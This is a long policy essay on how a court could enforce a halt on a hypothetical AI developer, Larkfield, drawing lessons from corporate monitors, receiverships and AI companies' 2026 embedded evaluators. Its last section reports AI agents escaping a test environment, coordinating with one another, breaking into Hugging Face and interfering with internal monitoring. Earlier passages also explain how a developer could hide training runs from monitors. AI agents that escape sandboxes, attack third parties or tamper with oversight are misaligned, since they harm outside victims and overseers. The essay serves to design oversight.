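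But the ban and the monitor served different purposes. The ban punished ZTE for a lie the department had already discovered, and could not have shown whether the discipline had taken place. When the department lifted the ban, it also wanted more observers inside the company than before. Nobody can tell how ZTE would have behaved if, from the start, it had faced a stronger monitor and a department ready to impose the same ban.

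Larkfield would also withstand a ban on supplies for longer, because a data centre uses the same chips for years, while a phone factory uses up chips every day. If the government stopped Nvidia from selling to Larkfield, Larkfield could still finish the training run it had already started. Huawei, another Chinese manufacturer, stockpiled chips before American restrictions took full effect in 2020, and by 2023 it was selling a phone with an advanced processor made in China.

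Cutting off some of Larkfield's supplies would have an immediate effect. If it rented half of its computing and its cloud providers cut it off, a 100-day training run would take 200 days. If the electricity company cut off a data centre, the run there would stop at once, along with every service to customers. The judge could make this the penalty for a breach by putting a cloud provider and an electricity company under standing orders to cut off specified machines when the monitor reports a breach. Larkfield would then know that the penalty did not depend on its own engineers to carry it out.

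### How visible the forbidden act is

The table compares the four cases with a halt at Larkfield. For ZTE, the forbidden act is the illegal exporting that its monitor was there to prevent.

| Company | Main evidence of a breach | Where the activity could move | Who could lift the order | What a breach risked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wells Fargo | Quarterly accounts | Other banks, through sales of loans | The Fed's board | Daily fines and tighter limits |
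| Boeing | Aircraft on the assembly line | Almost nowhere | The FAA | Aircraft it could not deliver |
| Philips Respironics | Machines leaving its plants | Plants outside the United States | The FDA, in writing | Contempt of court, including for executives |
| ZTE | Shipping and sales records | Intermediary companies | The Commerce Department | Loss of American parts |
| Larkfield | Chip records and power use | Rented machines, affiliates and other countries | The judge | Whatever the order specifies |

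Boeing's compliance was the easiest to check, because aircraft are visible. Wells Fargo's assets were not, but each loan had a borrower and each deposit had a depositor, so the bank's accounts had to agree with records that other people kept. ZTE shows how a company can evade such checks, because it had falsified its own records and traded through other companies. A secret AI training run may have no customer for months, so the matching records would be those of the electricity company and any cloud provider, neither of which can see what a calculation is for.

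Accounts also contain errors, and a developer could hide a small run in them. Suppose Larkfield's data centres can perform 2 × 10²⁴ operations a day, and the monitor can account for all but 1% of them, or 2 × 10²² operations a day. A run of 10²⁶ operations would take nearly 14 years at that rate, so Larkfield could not hide one there. But it could reach 10²³, the draft treaty's limit for post-training, in five days. To rule out that much unexplained computing over a year, the monitor would have to account for all but about 0.014% of the chips' work, which is more precise than a bank's auditors usually aim to be.

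The Wells Fargo comparison is therefore encouraging for large runs, where a monitor could verify the limit mostly by accounting. It is fairly discouraging for small runs, since a limit on post-training would still need the two-key approval described earlier.

### How easily the company can move it

Boeing could hardly have opened a secret airliner factory, but Philips could make machines abroad openly. It told customers that the decree would not affect its return to markets outside the United States, where the subsidiary and its contractors already made some of its machines. The decree permitted this because the FDA was mainly protecting American patients, and export controls were meant to stop those machines from coming back. Larkfield could train a model abroad and bring it home over the internet without going through customs, so the order would have to apply abroad as well.

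Wells Fargo complied partly by selling loans. The Fed had no reason to object, because it was worried about the bank's size and not about whether the loans existed. Similar sales by an AI developer could defeat the purpose of a halt. Larkfield could sell its chips and weights to a competitor that was under no order, and the competitor could finish the run with engineers hired from Larkfield. The judge could forbid Larkfield to transfer weights or sell chips without permission, but could not reasonably stop its engineers from changing jobs. The other large banks grew while Wells Fargo did not, and other AI developers would probably do the same unless the halt covered them too.

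### Who can lift the order, and what a breach would cost

The bank's release needed approval from several layers of officials and a board vote, and ZTE's took three months and the president's support. The US Senate voted to restore the ban on ZTE, but Congress dropped the provision from the final law. Cutting off supplies may therefore be powerful and still fail to maintain a halt, because the damage quickly gives other governments, employees and suppliers a reason to demand that supplies resume. Larkfield's order would be more durable if the judge could lift it only after holding a public hearing and finding that the danger had passed.

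Wells Fargo and Philips could also earn their release, which gave them a reason to hire staff, admit faults and welcome inspectors. Larkfield might not be able to earn its release. If the halt exists because nobody knows how to control more capable models, it may have to last until someone solves that problem. A judge could offer Larkfield another reward, such as fewer inspections after each year in which the monitor accounted for all of the company's computing.

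The biggest difference may be how much a company gains by breaking the order. A bank earns very roughly 1% a year on its assets, so if Wells Fargo had held $29 billion more than its order allowed for a quarter, it would have made about $70 million. Fines at the maximum daily rate would have exceeded $180 million over the same period, and the excess assets would have appeared in the bank's own report. An extra aircraft without a certificate would only have given Boeing something expensive to store.

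Larkfield could gain billions of dollars from one hidden run. Under the deterrence condition described earlier, only a far larger penalty, or the certain loss of the model, would make that run as unattractive as an extra quarter of growth is to a bank. Among the penalties in these cases, only the ban held in reserve against ZTE clearly approaches the necessary size, and the government reversed it within three months of using it.

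## When courts replaced monitors with receivers

A judge whose monitor keeps reporting violations can eventually put someone else in charge. New York City's jails and California's prison medical system both went from outside monitoring to something like a receiver. A court let the national leaders of the Teamsters, the American truck drivers' union, stay in office while a trustee ran one of the union's New Jersey branches. These cases allow a nearly direct comparison between monitoring managers and replacing them, although the judges wanted to improve the organisations rather than halt their work.

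### A decade of monitoring at Rikers Island

New York City holds most of its detainees on Rikers Island. In the class action *Nunez v. City of New York*, detainees accused officers of routinely using excessive force. The city settled in October 2015 by accepting a consent decree with hundreds of provisions, and Steve Martin became the monitor. Judge Laura Taylor Swain recounts what followed in her *Opinion and Order Regarding Appointment of a Nunez Remediation Manager* (2025).

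Martin had good access, and his team watched thousands of videos, filed more than 50 public reports and made over 700 recommendations. In 2018, he warned that the slow pace would become intolerable, and in 2019 he called it "glacial". The city agreed to three further orders in 2020 and 2021, and to a plan in 2022 that focused on basics such as staffing and locked doors. Five more orders followed in 2023.

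Violence in the jails increased anyway. By the monitor's figures, officers used force about twice as often per detainee in 2023 as in 2016. Stabbings and slashings rose from fewer than 200 in 2016 to more than 400 in both 2021 and 2022, although the jails held far fewer people. The pandemic was partly responsible, since thousands of officers stopped coming to work in 2021. Staff also reported serious incidents unreliably, so the true figures may be higher.

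By 2023, the jails department was also keeping things from Martin. In May, he described five deaths and serious injuries from the previous month, and the city admitted that it had not always reported to him or consulted him as it should have. In November, the department opened a special unit for arson suspects without telling him. He heard about it from an anonymous source, and the department closed the unit within a day of opening it. The judge held the department in contempt, then cleared the department once it had taken the steps she required.

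Martin learned of some events only from tips, but he identified the main problems early and kept reporting them for years. The monitorship failed mostly because nobody could make the city act on his findings.

### Why the judge took control from the city

The detainees' lawyers and the federal government asked for a receiver in November 2023. The city opposed the request but disputed few of the facts. A year after the request, Swain (2024) held the city in contempt of eighteen provisions. She then applied a seven-part test from the California prison case to decide whether to appoint a receiver. The test gives the most weight to the harm and to whether milder measures have failed. The table also shows how the test might apply to Larkfield after its monitor discovers one secret training run.

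| Test | Finding at Rikers | Larkfield after one secret run |
|---|---|---|
| Grave and immediate harm | Yes, with more violence than in 2015 | Probably, if the judge accepts that the model is dangerous |
| Milder measures have failed | Yes, after nine years of orders | Doubtful after a single breach |
| More orders would bring only confrontation and delay | Yes | Depends on how the managers respond |
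| Leaders cannot turn things round in time | Yes, despite a promising commissioner | No, since the leaders are capable but want to train |
| Bad faith | No finding | Likely, since the run was secret |
| Wasted resources | Yes, with plenty of staff badly deployed | Hardly relevant |
| A receiver would be fairly quick | Yes, given the size of the task | Yes, for shutting down chips |

The requirement that milder measures fail first works badly for a halt, because one successful breach defeats the halt. Larkfield's judge should therefore state in the original order that a single deliberate breach is enough to justify appointing a custodian.

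Swain considered other penalties and rejected them. The city had paid $37.2 million over claims against the jails in fiscal year 2022 without making the jails safer, and taxpayers would bear any fine. She also thought jailing officials would do little for reform.

The city wanted the court to give extra powers to its own jails commissioner, Lynelle Maginley-Liddie. As "compliance director" for up to five years, she could have hired senior staff without City Hall's approval, and only the court could have removed her. The city argued that this would avoid another layer of bureaucracy and keep a leader whom Martin had praised. Its consultant, Gary Raney, warned that changing leaders again would destabilise the department. But in 2024, giving evidence for the detainees, Raney had said that Miami-Dade's jails had needed an independent compliance director, the post he held there, to reform quickly.

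The judge agreed that the commissioner was doing well. But the commissioner would still have reported to the mayor on ordinary business, and the mayor could pressure her without dismissing her. A judge should be equally wary if Larkfield offered to make its own head of safety the custodian. *Federal judge refuses city's request to review Rikers receivership order* (Queens Daily Eagle, 2025) covers the city's last attempt to get its plan adopted, which failed that October.

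The detainees' lawyers had proposed a receiver with sweeping powers over everything in the court's orders, but their plan did not explain how the city would get control back. The judge instead created a "remediation manager" who has the commissioner's powers only where necessary to cure the contempt, including powers over hiring, firing, discipline and policy. The commissioner keeps her other duties, and the manager can give her orders but cannot dismiss her. Brennan Center (2025) describes the manager as a receiver in practice, and by amNewYork's count Rikers became the 13th American jail or prison system in federal receivership since 1979.

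The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York set out the final terms in its *Memorandum Order Concerning Revision of Proposed Remediation Manager Appointment Order* (2025). The city argued that federal prison law required the court to return each power almost as soon as the department complied. The judge called that untenable because the department had so often improved and then slipped back. She did shorten the wait, so that the manager loses authority over a subject about two months after Martin has rated the department substantially compliant for two six-month periods in a row. She also overruled objections to protecting the manager from lawsuits and extended the target for full compliance from three years to seven.

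The judge chose the manager on 27 January 2026, 426 days after the contempt finding. Arguments over the manager's powers, and then the search for someone to do the job, took up nearly all of that time. A Mississippi court took even longer over the Hinds County jail. It found grounds for a receiver in January 2023, but an appeals court sent the case back, and the trial court was still issuing its receivership order in June 2025. Larkfield's judge could name the custodian and set the custodian's powers and budget on the first day of the halt, leaving only a short hearing to hold after a breach.

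### The manager's first year

The judge picked Nicholas Deml, a former CIA officer who had run Vermont's prisons. According to Law360's *Judge Taps Ex-CIA, Corrections Pro To Clean Up NYC's Rikers*, he first had to discuss his pay and staffing with the city. His first plan, filed in July, described pervasive violence and unreliable basic practices. IBTimes UK's *'Mayor for All New Yorkers' Mamdani Visits Rikers for World Cup* reports that Deml's team walked into a housing unit filled with smoke from fires detainees had set, with alarms sounding and people pounding on their cell doors.

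Martin's reports since then are discouraging. The Nunez Independent Monitor's *Status Report* (2026), dated 30 September, found that constitutional violations persisted and some might have worsened. Officers left their posts for long periods, often without anyone noticing, and the department could not reliably say where all its staff were. Deml's team had nearly finished the first part of a study to determine where they were.

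The new commissioner, Stanley Richards, arrived early in the year with a reputation as a reformer. But on 1 September his chief of staff told department leaders not to share any idea, strategy or work with Deml, Martin or City Hall before briefing Richards. Staff also had to send a deputy commissioner minutes of every conversation with the court's two teams. Kost (2026) reports in *NYC jail reform seemed on track* that Martin learned of this from an anonymous tip. The department suspended the rule about minutes the next day, and Richards promised to address the complaint. The judge reminded the department that Martin could speak to any employee confidentially and that Deml had "unlimited access".

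A month later, Martin's team discovered a security memo from July 2023 that had led officers to strip-search some detainees whenever they left or returned to their cells, which went beyond the department's own policy. *Rikers detainees were routinely strip-searched in violation of policy, monitor finds* (Kost, 2026) reports that, according to the department, various leaders had not known about the memo either. Deml had held power over policy for most of the year, but he could not cancel the memo earlier because he did not know it existed. He joined Martin in asking the department to withdraw it, and the department agreed.

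The number of deaths is too small to show whether Deml has helped. At least nine people had died in the department's custody by 20 November (Pazmino, *Mamdani*), compared with fifteen in all of 2025, but only five had died in 2024, when there was a monitor and no manager. In December, Martin was still warning of an "ongoing risk of harm" (Lau, 2026, *An 'ongoing risk of harm' on Rikers Island persists, says federal monitor*).

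Ten months is too short to judge a reform that the court expects to take up to seven years, but the autumn's events show that someone can have legal control of an organization without knowing what happens inside it. A custodian at Larkfield might have authority over every engineer and still not know about a script that one of them wrote three years earlier to start training jobs at night. Because the old leadership stayed in place, Richards's office also remained between the manager and the staff. Larkfield's custodian would need independent chip records as much as a monitor would, and probably the power to dismiss the chief executive.

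### California's prison medical system

California's receivership is much older, so its results are clearer. In 2002, the state settled a class action called *Plata* by promising to repair medical care prison by prison, and court-appointed medical experts checked its progress. The state fell far behind. When Judge Thelton Henderson visited San Quentin prison in 2005, the main examination room had no sink. He concluded that, on average, one prisoner died needlessly every six or seven days. He decided to appoint a receiver, and the state did not appeal.

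Robert Sillen, who had managed public hospitals, took over in April 2006 on a salary of about $500,000. He had all the prison secretary's powers over medical care. State pay rules made it hard to recruit doctors and nurses, so he got Henderson to waive them, then raised salaries. He also quarrelled with much of the state government. In January 2008, Henderson replaced him with J. Clark Kelso, a law professor who had held several state posts.

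Kelso soon found that a receiver can control an organisation without controlling the money it needs. He asked for $8 billion to build facilities for 10,000 sick or disabled prisoners. When the state refused, he asked Henderson to hold the governor in contempt, and the state tried to end the receivership. An appeals court kept the receivership in place in 2010, but Kelso got far less than $8 billion. In 2013, he needed another court order before the state would move prisoners at high risk from valley fever, a fungal infection, out of two prisons where it was common.

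Care improved, although some of the numbers are less impressive than they first look. Reviewers working for the receiver classed 18 deaths as preventable in 2006 and three in 2007. The total including possibly preventable deaths rose from 66 to 68 over the same period, then fell to 46 in 2009. In inspections by the state's inspector general, who did not work for the receiver, the prisons' average scores rose from the low 70s to the high 80s, out of 100, over about five years. The receiver can't take all the credit, because a separate order, which the Supreme Court upheld in 2011, forced California to reduce overcrowding.

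The improvement was expensive, with medical spending roughly doubling in the receivership's first few years. In 2015, California spent $19,796 per prisoner on health care, according to the Pew Charitable Trusts, while the median state spent $5,720. Some of the difference comes from California's high wages and from lawsuits over mental health and dental care. The money also paid for treatment that the state should already have been providing, so it would be misleading to treat it as the cost of custody. A custodian who kept Larkfield's training chips switched off would not need a similar increase in spending.

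Kelso began returning medical care to the state in 2015, one prison at a time, and by 2025 he had returned it at most prisons. But the receivership was still in place after nineteen years. Larkfield's halt might have to last as long, and the receivership shows that a court can keep a custodian in charge under several governors and more than one judge.

In early 2014, Kelso took a step resembling a halt when he stopped admissions to a new prison hospital in Stockton, California, after it ran short of basics such as soap and catheters. The hospital had cost over $800 million, and the state was counting on its beds. He let admissions resume some months later. Kelso could stop admissions on his own authority, whereas the experts before 2006 would have had to write a report and wait.

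### The Teamsters and Local 560

In the 1980s, the Mafia controlled several branches of the Teamsters and helped choose the union's national presidents. The federal government first sued a single branch, Local 560 in New Jersey, under the racketeering laws. In 1984, a judge found that a group led by Anthony Provenzano, a member of the Genovese crime family, had ruled the branch for two decades through murder and intimidation. The judge ordered a trustee to replace the branch's entire executive board, but appeals delayed the trusteeship until June 1986.

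The first trustee made little progress, and within a year the judge replaced him with Edwin Stier, a former prosecutor. The union held its first free election in 1988. The judge had barred Michael Sciarra, a leader from the old regime, from running, so members elected his brother Daniel. If the trusteeship had ended then, the old regime's allies would have regained control of the union. Stier stayed on to supervise, and the court ended the trusteeship only in 1999, after members had elected officers with no ties to the old group.

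The government also wanted a trusteeship over the whole national union, but in 1989 it accepted a settlement that let the national leaders stay in office and keep negotiating with employers. Frederick Lacey, who later served as the monitor at Bristol-Myers Squibb, could discipline members and veto spending, contracts or appointments that would further racketeering. Other court officers investigated misconduct and supervised elections. Together, the officers had more power than an ordinary monitor but less than a receiver.

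The national leaders fought the settlement in court for years, but the court officers expelled or suspended hundreds of people. In 1991, members elected the union's president directly for the first time and chose a reformer, Ron Carey. After he won again in 1996, the supervisors discovered that his campaign had illegally used union money, and they overturned the result. The supervision continued in various forms until 2020 and cost the union well over $100 million.

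James Jacobs, a law professor at New York University, studied both cases. *The Liberation of IBT Local 560* (Jacobs and David Santore, 2001) presents the trusteeship as a success. *Breaking the Devil's Pact* (Jacobs and Kerry Cooperman, 2011) concludes that the national settlement greatly reduced the Mafia's influence but took decades of litigation. Jacobs and two other colleagues had also surveyed about twenty court-imposed union trusteeships in *The RICO Trusteeships after Twenty Years* (2004). They found that some had succeeded, some had failed, and others could not be judged for lack of information. The evidence is therefore too incomplete to support a precise success rate, especially since, as Ford and Hess noted, many trustees published no reports.

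Local 560 is the best evidence for removing managers. Its leaders profited from what the court wanted to stop, so they had no reason to cooperate with someone who only watched them. Larkfield's managers could have a similar conflict of interest without being criminals. The national settlement is the best evidence that a court can achieve a lot without a takeover, if the outsiders have a veto and can remove individuals.

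### Comparing the records

| Organisation and overseer | Duration | Known cost | Who lost authority | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rikers, monitor | Since 2015 | Fees paid by the city | Nobody | More violence than at the start |
| Rikers, remediation manager alongside the monitor | Since January 2026 | Staff and fees paid by the city | The commissioner, in areas of contempt | No clear improvement yet |
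| California prisons, medical experts | 2002–2006 | Experts' fees | Nobody | State missed its targets |
| California prisons, receiver | Since 2006 | Medical spending roughly doubled in the early years | The prison secretary, over medical care | Better care, and most prisons returned to the state |
| Teamsters nationally, court officers | 1989–2020 | Over $100 million | National leaders, in part | Direct elections and much less Mafia influence |
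| Local 560, trustee | 1986–1999 | No reliable total | The whole executive board | End of Mafia control |

The receivers and trustees did better than the monitors and experts in two of the three organisations, if we count the Teamsters' court officers as strong monitors who did reasonably well. But custody was slow in all three, and three organisations are far too few to support a general rule.

Receivers also usually inherit the worst cases. Suppose monitors are assigned to 100 organisations and reform 80 of them, and judges send the other 20 to receivers, who reform eight. Monitors then have a success rate of 80% and receivers 40%. But if receivers could also have reformed the 80 easier cases, their success rate across all 100 would have been 88%. Comparing the same organisation before and after a receiver takes over tends to overstate the receiver's effect, as it does for monitors who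 arrive just after a scandal.

A halt would also avoid most of the problems that slowed these custodians. Deml has to get thousands of officers to patrol and lock doors every day, and Kelso had to recruit doctors and build clinics. A custodian at Larkfield could keep a training cluster idle with a few trustworthy technicians and a locked power supply. If many engineers resigned in protest, reforming the company would become harder, but enforcing a halt might become easier. Policing AI agents in the parts of Larkfield that stayed open would be more like running a jail, because it would depend on many people doing dull checks properly every day.

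### The risk that the custodian restarts the work

Custody removes the people with the strongest motive to resume training, and it lets the custodian stop training without waiting for someone else to order it. The September directive at Rikers illustrates how managers who stay in office can keep trying to control what outsiders hear, even after a contempt finding.

But the custodian also takes control of the engineers, chips, data and weights, and could order training to restart. A monitor who wanted a forbidden model would have to persuade Larkfield's managers and engineers to build it. The custodian might restart training for respectable reasons, perhaps because creditors wanted their money or because officials decided that the country needed the model before a rival state built it.

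Governments have often taken over companies to keep work going. In 1946, President Truman seized American coal mines during a strike to keep them producing. In 1952, he tried to do the same with the steel mills, but the Supreme Court stopped him. The custodians at Rikers, in California and at Local 560 were likewise appointed to make an organisation work. If a judge copied one of their appointment orders without changing its purpose, he or she would be telling Larkfield's custodian to make the company better at developing AI.

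A rough calculation shows when the danger outweighs the benefit. Let *b* be the yearly rate at which Larkfield's managers would secretly break the halt under a monitor, and *c* the rate of secret breaches under a custodian. Let *r* be the extra rate at which the custodian, or whoever controls the custodian, would restart the work, beyond any chance that the government would have released a monitored Larkfield anyway. Custody makes the halt more durable only if

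*c* + *r* < *b*.

By the earlier formula for clean years, the halt has a chance of exp(−*hT*) of lasting *T* years at a total rate of *h*. Suppose *b* is 10% a year and *c* is 1%. With a monitor, the chance of five years without a breach is about 61%. With a custodian and an *r* of 5%, it is about 74%. If *r* is 15%, the chance drops to about 45%, so the takeover makes the halt less likely to last than it would be with a monitor. Nobody knows the real rates, but *r* depends heavily on who appoints the custodian. If the custodian is an agency head whom the president can fire, the president could order a restart the day policy changes, as the reversal of the ZTE ban suggests. A custodian who answers only to a court would at least have to ask a judge, and other parties could object.

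The judge could also lower *r* by letting the custodian stop work but not start it. Any new training would need the judge's permission after a public hearing, and a separate monitor would hold the second key to the chips. Rikers already has part of this arrangement, since Martin rates the department's compliance and Deml can't declare his own success. Michele Deitch and other experts Kost interviewed warned that having several people in charge could cause confusion, and having both a monitor and a receiver is nearly unprecedented. If any one of them could stop a job but none could start one alone, the confusion should matter less at Larkfield.

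## Outside evaluators inside AI companies in 2026

Outside evaluators entered AI companies in 2026 by invitation, after an embarrassing summer for the industry. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that opposed OpenAI's move away from nonprofit control, reports that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from each other exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that around 700 joined the attack. OpenAI did not realise that its own models were responsible until after Hugging Face had disclosed the attack.

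On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay arguing that AI companies must improve their models more slowly, and pledged to admit independent evaluators. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised outsiders "employee-like access". Six days after the essay, Anthropic chose the consulting company Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, leads the work. On 29 September, President Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is voluntary and which no court can enforce. OpenAI described the accord as including a promise to accept independent assessments of its safety controls, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four research organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce.

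Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes embedded evaluators who watch models during training, follow decisions about how to build and release them, and talk directly to employees. A monitor enforcing a halt would need to do all of this. The terms the two companies offered are therefore useful evidence of how much access an AI developer will give voluntarily.

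### What the evaluators examine

METR's assignment at OpenAI concerns reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. The table compares this assignment with the other four.

| Evaluator | Company | Time and staff | Subject | An important limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faculty | Anthropic | Details unsettled | Models, safeguards and whether Anthropic keeps its safety commitments | No agreed standard for what it may see or report |
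| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Six people for four months | Whether models secretly work against OpenAI, and whether OpenAI would notice | OpenAI decides whom it may interview |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | Unspecified | The inner workings of models during training | OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience |
| METR | OpenAI | Unspecified | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | It covers only that run |
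| Transluce | OpenAI | Six weeks | The quality of OpenAI's tests for deception and similar faults | It cannot publish results on models used only inside OpenAI |

Most of the evaluators' work at OpenAI is about how models behave. Apollo, for example, will assess whether training encouraged models to subvert OpenAI's safeguards, whether hard testing brings out such behaviour, whether models have attempted it during internal use, and whether their reasoning would reveal it. thezvi, an AI newsletter that reprints much of the agreements, points out that none of the four evaluators will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. But a halt restricts what the company does, and an evaluator could establish that Larkfield's chatbot never deceives anyone without knowing that Larkfield had trained a forbidden successor.

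METR comes closest to having the records needed to monitor a halt. It will get saved versions of the model from the chosen run, transcripts of what the model did, and OpenAI's records of suspected misbehaviour, and it can set its own priorities in examining them. This access is useful for learning about one run, but a monitor also has to establish that there are no other runs. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), METR wrote in October that outside experts would ideally have an employee's access to a company's code and infrastructure. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the agreed scope was narrower than METR had proposed. A second, broader assessment of OpenAI's monitoring depends on the two organisations agreeing on its scope.

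The visits are also short. Suppose Larkfield starts a forbidden 100-day run on a random day of the year. The probability that a six-week visit overlaps with any part of it is about

(100 + 42) / 365 ≈ 39%,

and the evaluators would still have to notice the run. If Larkfield knew the dates of the visit, it could start the day after the evaluators left. Transluce planned to begin its pilot in early December and to return in early 2027 for about eight weeks, with broader access. That is still a long way from a bank examiner's permanent desk.

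### Who chooses and pays them

Each member of Transluce's team needs OpenAI's approval. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that OpenAI can screen them for problems with security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. OpenAI has good reason to be careful, because an evaluator who copied a model's weights could do enormous damage. But a company could use the same power to keep out its critics. At Larkfield, an independent body could do the security screening, and the company could take any other objection to the judge.

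Anthropic pays Accenture directly, though it said when announcing this that pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for such work. Anthropic's share comes to at least $200 million a year, more than ten times the yearly cost of an average corporate monitor. The comparison is loose because Anthropic is also paying to develop a new kind of service, but it suggests that large AI companies could easily afford a much stronger monitor than the usual one.

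On the day Anthropic announced its deal with Accenture, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter asking for evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* lists their minimum conditions. AI companies should not own or govern an evaluator, the evaluator should have no other significant business with them, and its pay should not depend on its findings. Accenture has difficulty meeting the second condition. It earns money by helping clients use AI, and in December 2025 it announced a joint business group with Anthropic to bring Claude, Anthropic's model, to those clients. A harsh report on Claude could therefore hurt Accenture's sales.

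Goodfire has a different potential conflict of interest. OpenAI reportedly considered buying it for more than $5 billion, and thezvi thinks its assignment looks like contract work. But Goodfire reportedly turned OpenAI down, which is some evidence that it values its independence.

Transluce accepts no payment for its pilot, although OpenAI pays for computing and provides devices and workspace. METR says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives, and it has discussed funding its own work at Anthropic. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has nevertheless questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Paying evaluators from a central fund, as in the Gujarat pollution experiment, would remove the financial pressure on them but would not affect their friendships with a company's investors and staff.

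### What they may publish

Earlier in 2026, METR assessed several AI developers at once. According to its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and private information about how the company used and monitored them. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies approved which non-public facts could appear in the public report.

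The November agreements are somewhat better for the public. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Transluce controls its own report and will disclose which access requests OpenAI declined. It can also say if a redaction meaningfully affects its conclusions, so readers would at least know that something was missing.

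The ban on Transluce publishing results about internal-only models is a more serious problem for a halt. A model that Larkfield had trained in secret would be internal-only, so the same rule would prevent an evaluator from telling the public about the most important breach it could find. Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit behind OpenAI. That is a sensible way to protect trade secrets, provided that the committee acts on what it receives. Larkfield's monitor should send an equivalent report to the judge.

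### Talking to employees

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) compares these terms with Altman's promise of employee-like access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four evaluators seemed to have permission to talk to employees. None of the four can read Slack, the staff's internal messaging service. She argued that employees help evaluators notice what they have overlooked. Transluce also says that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

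Apollo may speak to employees OpenAI has approved. If someone else approaches its team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before talking with them substantively. It can publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though it can report that OpenAI refused to confirm something. The monitor at Rikers Island learned from anonymous sources about a hidden arson unit and an order restricting what staff shared with him. An OpenAI employee who approached Apollo with a similar secret would have to expect Apollo to involve OpenAI before discussing it.

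OpenAI defends the arrangement as a first step. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the evaluators were getting deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models. Gaby Raila, a spokesperson, told NPR that no standards exist for embedded evaluations and that OpenAI expects to deepen the relationships over time. Evaluators can ask to interview people who are not on the approved list, and the company has a process for confirming what they learn informally.

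Some caution is reasonable, because years of internal messages probably contain passwords, customers' secrets and private complaints, and OpenAI had just discovered that its own agents could steal credentials. But the lack of standards doesn't explain the narrow terms very well, because there were no standards in September either, when Altman made his promise. thezvi welcomes the agreements but thinks OpenAI appears to be retreating from that promise. The terms of the second round, in 2027, should make it clearer whether the first was a cautious start.

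Three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October object more strongly, saying that the November terms make it easy for OpenAI to hide what it wants to. All three had been closely involved with METR's report on the Hugging Face attack. The newsletter thezvi reports that OpenAI's ostensible reason for firing them was that they had shared information inappropriately during an outside safety collaboration, and it takes no position on whether the firings were justified. One of the researchers, Mikita Balesni, recalled that outside auditors were negotiating for small improvements in access during his last week at the company. He asked colleagues why this was necessary after Altman's public commitment, and "nobody had a good answer".

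The researchers may have broken a legitimate rule, and their dismissal may also frighten other employees who deal with evaluators. They have a grievance against OpenAI, and OpenAI has an interest in treating the dispute as one about confidentiality. An outsider could not judge who was right without knowing exactly what the researchers shared and what permission they had. A court could avoid much of this uncertainty at Larkfield by letting any employee give the monitor any record and requiring the judge's permission before the company punished anyone for doing so.

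### What three people could review in six days

METR sent two of its staff to OpenAI to investigate the Hugging Face attack, together with Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher from another nonprofit. They initially had two days on site, and OpenAI invited them back twice, bringing the total to six days.

If all three worked ten hours a day, they had 180 hours in total, or about nine seconds for each of the 70,000 messages and files. So they had to give much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described in their report as having "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". Greenblatt wrote afterwards that the agents' analysis was often wrong, overconfident, hard to understand or missing important details.

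Investigators can check an AI system's reading by sampling it, but a small sample can miss rare errors. Suppose the AI marks nearly all of the 70,000 items as harmless, and investigators reread 300 of those at random and find no mistakes. They can then be about 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%, which still allows for almost 700 important items that the AI missed. To be equally confident that it missed fewer than seven, they would have to reread more than 20,000.

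The team still published its findings by the end of August, so a few outsiders can do useful work quickly. But the team was reconstructing an attack that everybody knew had happened, whereas Larkfield's monitor might be looking for a run that never took place, or for one whose records the company had deleted. Enforcing a ban on AI agents doing research would require the same kind of reading as METR's investigation, but with new material arriving every day.

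AI agents have also interfered with OpenAI's internal monitoring, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit*. Larkfield's tamper-proof logs would therefore have to be out of reach of its agents as well as its engineers.

### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI had several chances to stop the testing that led to the attack. Not For Private Gain reports that the company's responders linked suspicious activity to the evaluation on 27 June, but advised that stopping it "was not required". On 4 July, agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed its hacking evaluations three days later, and the attack on Hugging Face began within a week. OpenAI's systems for reading its models' reasoning were not running on these evaluations.

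In August, OpenAI suspended some training and testing because its next model, Astra, was approaching what the company calls a critical level of hacking ability. On 18 August, it announced that it would slow its training while it adopted new safeguards. It restarted its largest training run on 28 August.

OpenAI imposed this partial halt on itself and decided which work to stop and when to resume it. The first embedded evaluators had not yet arrived to check the halt, and METR's visits concerned the July attack. OpenAI paused more work in September, and Anthropic paused some of its own in 2026, but neither company gave an outsider the power to keep the work stopped. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic, ACN To Invest $1B Each In Frontier AI Evaluation* reports that Anthropic intends to keep training and releasing frontier models while evaluators work there.

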